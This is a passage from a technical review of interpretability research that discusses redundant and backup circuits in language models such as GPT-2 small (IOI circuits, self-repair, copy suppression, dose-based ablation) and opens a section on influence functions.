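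The overlap is much higher for components than for connections. Of the heads and MLP layers that appear in either IOI circuit, 64.2% appear in both. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. Still, A and B mostly connect the same components differently, unlike the two heads in the Curie case, which are separate.

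Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. However, each circuit keeps only about 3% of the model's connections, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly have none in common, and the penalty discouraged the search from reusing any. The 11 shared connections also got more than 90% of sentences right on their own. The results are therefore also consistent with the 20 circuits sharing one small mechanism and differing in the connections around it.

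### Sufficient alone, but not inside the model

When Chen and colleagues removed only A, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of B's connections were still in place. Removing only B left accuracy at 45.8%. If A and B overdetermined the answer, the model would still answer well with one of them removed. The circuits therefore behave like the two matches that are both needed to burn down the forest, and the but-for test identifies both as causes.

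The search objective makes this result likely because it favors circuits whose removal makes the model fail. The search therefore tends to reject a circuit that has a working substitute elsewhere in the model. If GPT-2 did contain two fully redundant circuits, the objective would favor combining them into one.

Two explanations are plausible for why B works alone but fails when only A is removed. One is that B needs the 96 connections it shares with A, which are removed along with A. The other is interference from the roughly 30,000 connections that belong to neither circuit. These are inactive when B runs alone but active when only A is removed, and they could push the model toward the wrong name or change the inputs that B's components receive.

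Each explanation has some evidence. The researchers found three connections that all 20 circuits contain, and removing these lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, so losing a few shared connections can disable a circuit. But removing the same three from the full model lowered its accuracy to 31.2%, well below the roughly 50% expected if the model had only lost the relevant information. The remaining connections must therefore push the model toward the wrong name in most sentences.

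Two further runs would help distinguish the explanations. One would remove only the 1,062 connections that A doesn't share with B. If the model still did the task, the shared connections would explain the original failure. If the model failed, interference would be the better explanation. The other would test B alone without the 96 shared connections to see whether it needs them.

Interference can make two circuits look redundant when the model needs both. Suppose A and B each add 4 to the logit difference in favor of the correct name, and everything else in the model subtracts 6. The full model has a difference of 2 and answers correctly. Either circuit is sufficient in isolation, where it gives a difference of 4. But both are necessary in the full model, because removing either one lowers the difference to $-2$ and the model gives the wrong name. In real circuits, B's components also take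 input from A's, so the results of running a circuit alone and of removing it can differ in more ways.

Overdetermination requires each cause to be sufficient in the circumstances that actually held. Running a circuit with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero tests whether the circuit is sufficient in different circumstances. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition excludes this kind of test because those connections were not at zero when the full model ran.

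### Three connections that the model can lose one at a time

The three connections that all 20 circuits contain form a single path. The input feeds the first MLP layer, which feeds head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), which feeds the output. The path enters the head through its value input, which determines what the head copies. Separate query and key inputs determine where the head looks. With everything else set to zero, these three connections still got 86.7% of the IOI sentences right. Chen and colleagues also removed them from the full model in every combination:

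| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These three connections are redundant causes inside the working model. Testing pairs of connections would find all three, but testing one at a time would find none. Like the three half-doses of poison, any two are enough, but no single one keeps the model working once the other two are gone, so they don't overdetermine the answer in the strict sense. But accuracy is a coarse measure, so removing one connection may still have lowered the logit difference considerably.

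The pattern is strange for three links in a chain, because cutting one link stops the path as completely as cutting two. The second cut must therefore matter because these connections do something outside that path. For example, once the head can no longer write directly to the output, its value input can still affect the answer through later components that read from the head.

Like sufficiency, necessity depends on which other connections are present. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable, which is true in the full model. In the three-connection circuit, however, each one is indispensable because the input has no other way to reach the output.

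The path may also do the task differently when it runs alone. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that in the full model lowers the score of the name it attends to, which is usually the right answer. In the isolated circuit, the head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it presumably attends to every word equally. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's score more. If this explanation is correct, the isolated head favors the right name by penalizing repeated names.

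When the researchers prohibited all three connections, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then divided the sentences by the order of the names and, for each half, found small, accurate circuits that used none of the three connections. They infer that these connections seem essential only when researchers treat the two kinds of sentence as one task.

However, each half is an easier task than the whole. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and the second in the other. An example from the first half is "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". A circuit could therefore complete every sentence in one half correctly by using only the position of the names, without detecting which name is repeated. Finding such a circuit would not show that the model has a second way of doing the original task.

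### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. Its main experiment uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. The experiment copies the neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

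The study covers three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Patching all 12 selected neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, where a case is one question in one model. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped it. In 17 of the 28 cases, the selected neurons included at least two non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer alone. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. The cutoff of 4 was chosen after some of the results were known, so these two proportions are only suggestive.

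Additive effects could produce this pattern. Suppose patching any one of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 3.5, any four neurons can flip the answer, and the group contains three sets of four that don't overlap. If it starts at 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight, and any two sets of eight must overlap. In the experiments, effects were close to additive. The scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets in a typical case.

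Being able to flip an answer is also different from being able to produce it. If patching either of two separate sets is enough to change "Scar" to "Simba", then "Scar" depended on both sets keeping their original activations, so the two sets are joint causes of "Scar". If the experimenter patches both sets in the same run, "Simba" is overdetermined, because either patch would have been enough.

If two sets redundantly supported "Scar", by contrast, patching either set alone would leave the answer unchanged, and only patching both would flip it. Confident answers rarely had disjoint subsets that could each flip the answer, so they are better candidates for such redundancy than uncertain ones. In the four cases where even patching the full group did not flip the answer, the original difference was at least 4.6.

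The evidence for the disjoint subsets is also weaker than the evidence for the flips by full groups. The disjoint subsets meet a criterion based on the logits of two possible answers, but the study did not check them by having the model write out its answer. It did this for four small subsets that flip the Lion King question in one model. Each produced "Simba", but all four shared two neurons, so they were not disjoint. Part of the effect is general disruption, because activations from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the logit difference substantially.

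An earlier experiment in the same paper shows a problem with setting components to zero. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a small model's logit difference on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about any particular city. When Chen and colleagues set most of GPT-2's connections to zero, they probably removed many such signals, so a circuit that succeeds in that test has to work without signals that are always present in the real model.

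### Why behavior doesn't identify a single circuit

A circuit is identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, they found that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

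Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidates, so an unreliable search can't explain these results; the criteria themselves allow several answers. A network with several circuits that each reproduce its behavior alone isn't necessarily redundant, because it may still fail when it loses any one of them, as in the example where the rest of the model subtracts 6.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits, based on counting. Suppose a test measures $D$ scores and can distinguish $K$ levels of each, so that there are at most $K^D$ possible results. A model with $|E|$ connections has $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If

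$$\binom{|E|}{s} > K^D$$

then at least two circuits must give the same result. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ possible circuits of 1,000 connections. With 100 levels per score, these outnumber the possible results of a test with 900 scores. A further counting condition ensures that the two circuits have little overlap.

This argument shows that two circuits must agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model. Nearly all of those $10^{1900}$ circuits presumably do the task badly, and two of them could agree because they make the same errors. To reach its conclusion about accurate circuits, the theorem assumes that their outputs are close to the full model's. It also leaves out layer normalization and treats the effects of connections as approximately additive. The theorem makes it plausible that multiple accurate circuits exist, but it doesn't prove that every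 accurate circuit has an alternative.

### Redundancy in the model and instability in the search

Two searches can return different circuits even if the model does the task in only one way. Chen and colleagues showed this by repeatedly running a greedy search called ACDC, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. That order doesn't affect the model's computation. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them. OR gates in the model could cause this variation, but so could small differences between unimportant connections.

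How much circuits vary between runs also depends on the standard they must meet. When circuits found with a search method called Edge Pruning had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, all runs agreed on 226 of 787 connections. When the circuits only had to do well on the IOI task, all runs agreed on 35 of 644. Many circuits can choose the right name, but fewer can also match the model's other predictions, so some of the variety comes from the weaker requirement.

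The method for scoring components can affect which ones end up in a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two scoring methods on six tasks and five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%. Removing one task's circuit also reduced accuracy on other tasks nearly as much as removing those tasks' own circuits. So when two circuits for the same task differ, the difference can come from the scoring methods rather than from the model having two ways to do the task.

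*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits do different things. In its main task, a model sees a row of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The researchers used five conditions, one for each of four levels of word rarity and one for a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

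The circuits varied a good deal. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same level of rarity. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on test data from other runs as on data from their own runs. Connections that seemed specific to one condition helped 81% to 97% as much on the other conditions. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The paper concludes that the search draws different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits that implement one mechanism.

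This result also suggests caution about the 11 connections that Chen and colleagues found in all 20 of their circuits. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of the circuits' accuracy, far less than those common to most conditions. The count of 11 excludes any connection that appears in only 19 of the 20 circuits, so comparing it with the number of connections that appear in at least one circuit makes the circuits look more different than they are.

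Tests of this kind can miss real differences, so the researchers also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from memory after another. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same search then found circuits that overlapped by only 21% on average, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be harder to separate.

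*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often failed on other versions that differed in surface features such as complexity. These circuits may each handle different inputs. If so, they aren't redundant, because one can't replace another on any particular input.

The table lists tests that help distinguish these possibilities.

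| Possible reason that two circuits differ | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The search is unstable | Repeat it on the same kind of data | The connections change but the circuits perform equally well |
| Different inputs use different mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other's inputs | Each circuit fails on the other's inputs |
| The model contains redundant circuits | Remove each circuit from the full model, then both | The model survives either removal but not both |

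By this standard, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides direct evidence of an unstable search and of several interchangeable minimal circuits. The paper describes redundancy in the model itself as consistent with its results but not conclusively shown, and notes that specific evidence would require removing several circuits. Removing one circuit at a time reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to below 0.5% for the other six. No complete second route was working in the rest of the model, although individual connections could still have had substitutes.

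Researchers can also look for a backup circuit by removing the main one and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this and found almost no replacement, even when it removed only the main circuit's 20 most necessary connections. This makes a compact backup unlikely, but a backup could still be spread across many connections or require a different search objective to find.

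## Backup components and self-repair as possible cases of preemption

In 2022, researchers switched off the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to supply the answer to a task, and the model still gave the answer because later heads had changed their behavior. Other studies have since found that larger models also make up for much of the loss when a component is ablated, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair looks like preemption, with a backup that acts only when the main cause is missing. But an ablation can also have little effect because it reduces activity that had been counteracting the component, or because it rescales the rest of the model's activity.

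### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that write directly to the output in the IOI task. For each head, they replaced what it sends straight to the output with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed. Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), called the Name Movers, raised the correct name's score the most. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called the Negative Name Movers, lowered it.

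Ablating all three Name Movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search with those heads ablated, some heads that had previously contributed only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now increased it. They chose eight heads that now had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group, and named them Backup Name Movers.

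They describe this choice as arbitrary, and the eight heads don't behave alike. Four attend and copy much as Name Movers do, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to the wrong name. The outputs of two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed in response to the ablation, because these heads run in parallel with the first two Name Movers and before the third. If their effect on the answer grew, the change happened later in the model, perhaps in the final rescaling.

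Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups, but models can develop self-repair without it.

### Direct effects, total effects and the gap between them

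Self-repair is the difference between two measurements of the same component. The total effect is what ordinary ablation measures, with every later component free to respond. The direct effect holds all the other components at the values they had in the original run. With $Z$ for the component, $z'$ for its replacement value, $M$ for the other components, $m$ for their original values and $Y$ for the logit of the answer:

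$$\text{TE} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$
$$\text{DE} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z', M = m)) - Y$$

Measuring a component's total effect is a but-for test. Measuring its direct effect is a test that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition allows, in which every other component is held at its actual value. The amount of self-repair is therefore the difference between the two results.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A negative result for a head that had raised the logit means the ablation also damaged later components.

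McGrath and colleagues measured both effects on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then checked how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. In their first example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads.

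Many later MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top answer in the intact model, and they also changed after the ablation, lowering it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention compensated more when the ablated layer came early. When it was layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

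McGrath and colleagues separate these responses with a small model. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$. Two different rules for $f$ make the output immune to changing $x$ to zero:

$$\text{Erasure: } f = -x \qquad\quad \text{Backup: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ablating $x$ has no total effect under either rule. Under the erasure rule, the output was already zero because $f$ cancelled $x$. Under the backup rule, the output is $u$ both before and after ablation, but something else produces it afterward, so only this rule describes preemption.

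### Copy suppression and suppressed copying

Both kinds of response occur in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Removing everything the head does except this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

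This explains why head 10.7 makes the right answer less likely in the IOI task. The Name Movers promote "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so 10.7 suppresses it. Without the Name Movers, 10.7 has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the Name Movers with activations from sentences about unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended about equally to the right and wrong names.

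The suppression is useful in the intact model because head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident. Removing the head's direct effect leaves the model slightly underconfident overall. We therefore need not assume that training prepared the head for the loss of a Name Mover.

To measure its share of self-repair, McDougall and colleagues compared how much each later component contributed to the logit difference before and after they ablated the Name Movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. The rest came from other components, including the backup heads, which respond in a different way:

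| Type of head | When a Name Mover promotes a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its score |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score |

The evidence for the backup row comes from the model's weights. Using 141 names, McDougall and colleagues calculated how a Name Mover's output changes the queries of later heads. They found that it makes backup heads attend less to the name the Name Mover has copied. Without the Name Mover, the backup heads attend to that name and copy it themselves. This has the same structure as the poisoning example, where Backup does not act because Assassin already has.

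It is less clear what the backup heads detect. Removing the part of a Name Mover's output that directly raises the name's logit hardly changed how most backup heads responded, so some other part of the output must suppress them. The negative heads do respond to the part that raises the logit. Adding increasing amounts of it to their input made them attend more and more to the right name, but the backup heads showed no matching decline.

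Rushing and Nanda suggest that the heads may not have fixed roles. On more varied text, the "backup" heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also do so in the IOI task if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads can move names, and that the earliest one both does so and signals that it is done. The main cause and the backup would then follow the same rule and differ only in their order, like Suzy and Billy throwing at the same bottle. Rushing and Nanda also note that some other types of head don't seem to have backups.

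### Rescaling and noise

Most of this evidence comes from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect, a sign of self-repair, but the repair was seldom complete. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

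Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or neuron could respond. The cause is the final layer normalization. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, $S$ falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head in the last layer, the change in the right token's logit is

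$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

A small change in scale can hide a large part of a head's contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so rescaling makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss.

For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases when the researchers replaced its output with outputs from other text, and in every case when they set its output to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

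They also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. A few neurons that normally oppose the head's contribution, and oppose it less when the head is ablated, often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, for example, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens.

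Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. The rescaling result made them more cautious, because an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Researchers may then learn little from the model's response about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

### What each explanation predicts

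A complete ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because different mechanisms can produce the same total effect. Weakening the component in steps gives more information. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score for "Warsaw", but removing it lowers the score by only 1. The table shows four ways the rest of the model could make up the other 3.

| Main head adds | Backup with a switch | Gradual backup | Counterweight | Other components, rescaled |
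|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 12.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 14.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

A backup with a switch does nothing until the main head's signal falls below some level, then starts to help. A counterweight always opposes the main head in proportion to its signal, so the opposition shrinks linearly to zero as the signal does. Rescaling multiplies everything by the same positive factor (rising evenly to 1.25 here), so it can enlarge a component's contribution but never change its sign, and a component that opposed the answer would oppose it more.

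If self-repair is instead a reaction to unnatural values, it should depend on which replacement value the experimenter uses, and it should be weaker when that value stays within the range that real inputs produce.

The gradual backup is harder to recognize because its contribution, like the counterweight's, rises linearly by 0.75 for each unit the main head loses. The difference is that in the intact model, the gradual backup contributes nothing while the counterweight opposes the answer. Once the main head is gone, the gradual backup supports the answer by itself and the counterweight contributes nothing.

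### The dose study

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of stepwise experiment in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair happens mainly because the components that seem to compensate already oppose the main one in the intact model, and ablation merely releases them.

In Ahmad and colleagues' main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. The study covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. It uses only the pairs that a model judges correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict. They call these neurons the core.

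They then varied the core's signal on a scale they call the dose, $\lambda$. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the present statement. The experimenter sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $0$ it favors neither verdict, and at $-1$ it has the value from the partner statement. Suppose its value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner. At $\lambda = 0$ its value is then the midpoint, 4. Zero ablation would set the neuron to 0, a dose of $\lambda = -2$, which would remove the signal for "true" and also push the neuron well past its value for "false".

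Every standard ablation applies some dose, usually one the experimenter doesn't know. Replacing a neuron's value with its average gives a dose near 0 over a balanced set of statements, but the dose for a single pair can be large if the neuron's two values are close together, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the study. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such uncontrolled doses explain some of the noise in earlier work.

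At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose. The contribution $E_r$ is the margin that this second replacement removes. A positive value means that the component supports the right verdict. They fitted a straight line to the results:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

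The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core favors neither verdict, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. They call one with a positive slope a relay because it passes on the core's signal.

They tested 81 components that come after the core, mostly single neurons but also some directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then tested them at $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The lines accounted for 65% of the variation in the new results in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

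One neuron in the last layer of Qwen shows the pattern clearly. Its fitted line gives contributions of about −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core favors neither verdict, and −0.63 when the core has the partner's value. Weakening the core makes the neuron oppose the right verdict less, which would count as repair in an ablation study. The neuron begins to support the right verdict only after the core has gone past the partner's value. By then the experimenter has made the core strongly favor the wrong verdict, and the neuron is still opposing the core.

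Rescaling can't explain a change of sign like this one. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much the final normalization changed in three of the four models, using 50 pairs in each, and calculated that this could account for at most 4.5% of the response in one prominent counterweight per model. In half the cases, rescaling would have pushed the contribution the wrong way. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because swapping one signal for another needn't shorten the residual stream as deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

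### How much the straight lines show

The dose study provides strong evidence that standing opposition exists and that its release can look like a new contribution in ordinary ablations, but weaker evidence that self-repair generally works this way.

Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components for outputs that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to that selection. The main experiment also covers only one task and takes measurements at a single token.

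The count of 68 includes every component whose slope was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fitted it poorly. The new doses lay between those already used, so predicting the responses to them mainly shows that the responses are smooth. A slight curve through the same three points gave squared errors about a sixth as large as the straight line's. Below $-1$, most responses leveled off and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines, so the researchers limit the law to doses between $-1$ and 1.

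A smooth response is evidence against a backup with a sharp switch, but not against a gradual one, which the study would also label a counterweight because its slope is negative. At least one component in the published fits, a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral, looks like a gradual backup. It has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the core favors neither verdict. Its effect is less than 2% of the model's usual margin.

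Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights by measuring how closely the core's output matches what the later component reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. They take this as evidence that the coupling is a property of the trained model and not an artifact of the experiment. But a backup would have such a coupling too, because its activity has to depend on whether the main component has acted.

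Their second experiment returned to the IOI task, where researchers had already identified the backup heads. They swapped the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 between two versions of a sentence with the names exchanged, using 300 pairs. Ten heads from the published circuit come late enough in the model to respond to the swap. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

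Three of the ten heads didn't fit. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, and 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because much of the core's influence reaches it through 10.7. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers included 10.7 in the swap. All ten heads passed under a second comparison setup, the one used in the main experiment, though the lines then predicted the new doses less accurately.

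The seven heads that fit are a mixed group. One is 10.0, the third Name Mover, which supports the right name in the intact model. Its negative slope means it supports the name more when the other two weaken, so calling it a counterweight is misleading. Another, 11.6, appears in the study as a backup head but is not one of the eight Wang and colleagues chose. The heads that most resemble true backups gave the weakest results. Of the four that Wang and colleagues found to behave like Name Movers, 9.0 could not be tested, 10.1 and 10.6 were the two that barely responded, and 10.10 had a slope of only −0.02.

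The design may explain why, because swapping names changes which name the Name Movers write but not the fact that they write one. If backup heads stay inactive in response to a signal that some head has already written a name, that signal is the same in both versions of the sentence and persists at every dose between them. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backup heads respond mostly to something other than the name itself. Testing it would require also reducing, in steps, the part of the Name Movers' output that both versions share. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

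### Preemption or cancellation

A backup in the philosophical sense has to be able to produce the outcome, and something about the main cause has to prevent it from doing so. A counterweight meets neither condition. Head 10.7 lowers the right name's score while the Name Movers are working, and when they stop, it mostly just stops lowering the score. This is cancellation, as in the earlier example of a head that adds 4 to a score and a later head that subtracts 4 in response. The main head causes the later head to work partly against the answer, so the later head is not a second potential cause of it.

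After Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, head 10.7 slightly favored the right name, which a pure counterweight wouldn't do. It may lower the repeated name's score more than the right name's, as it seems to do in the isolated three-connection circuit. If so, it still helps by suppressing the repeated name rather than by taking over the Name Movers' role.

The backup heads are better candidates. They can copy the right name, but the Name Movers' output turns their attention away from it. Like the variable for Billy's rock hitting an intact bottle, this reduced attention shows that something blocked the backup in the actual run. Under Dyrkolbotn's principle that preemption requires proof, a claim of preemption needs evidence of this kind. The case most resembles early preemption, since the backup is blocked before it contributes. The preemption is a matter of degree, though, because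 some of these heads already contributed a little in the intact model.

In rescaling, the other components were already contributing, and their contributions have a larger effect once ablating the head reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rescaling therefore fits neither description. If those components would have been enough to produce the answer without the ablated head, the original answer was closer to a case of overdetermination than of preemption.

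The modified Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because in both cases ablating the main head while holding the later component at its original output reveals the main head's full contribution, a drop of 4 in the table's example. Ablating the later component does distinguish them. Ablating an inactive backup changes nothing while the main head works, but ablating both lowers the score from 4 to 0. Ablating the counterweight alone raises the score from 1 to 4, and ablating both gives 0, the same as ablating only the main head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses joint ablations to search for dormant backups and reports finding some.

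In the IOI task, the 39% of self-repair that comes from the two negative heads is mostly cancellation. Preemption could account for part of the remaining 61%, but nobody has measured how much of that 61% comes from heads that the Name Movers were suppressing.

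## Redundant training examples and influence functions

Measuring the effect of ablating a component takes one run of the model, but measuring the effect of removing a training document requires retraining, so researchers usually estimate it with an influence function. When several documents contain the same fact, the estimate for each one tends to be close to zero. This is partly because the documents are redundant, so removing only one and retraining would change very little. It is also partly due to errors in the estimate and the way attribution methods turn gradients into scores.

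### The influence function

Influence functions come from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to machine learning. They start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $\bar L(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ training examples, then give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\bar L(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)\right]$$

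At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla \bar L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the change in the parameters and applying the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on the loss for a query $q$:

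$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the estimated change in the query's loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z, q)/n$. If this estimate is positive, $z$ was helping the model on the query.

The gradient of the training loss gives the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters, and it is larger for examples that the model fits badly. The gradient of the query loss shows which parameter changes matter for the query. The inverse Hessian between them measures how easily the parameters can move in each direction. If moving in some direction would raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature in that direction is high and the influence is low. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

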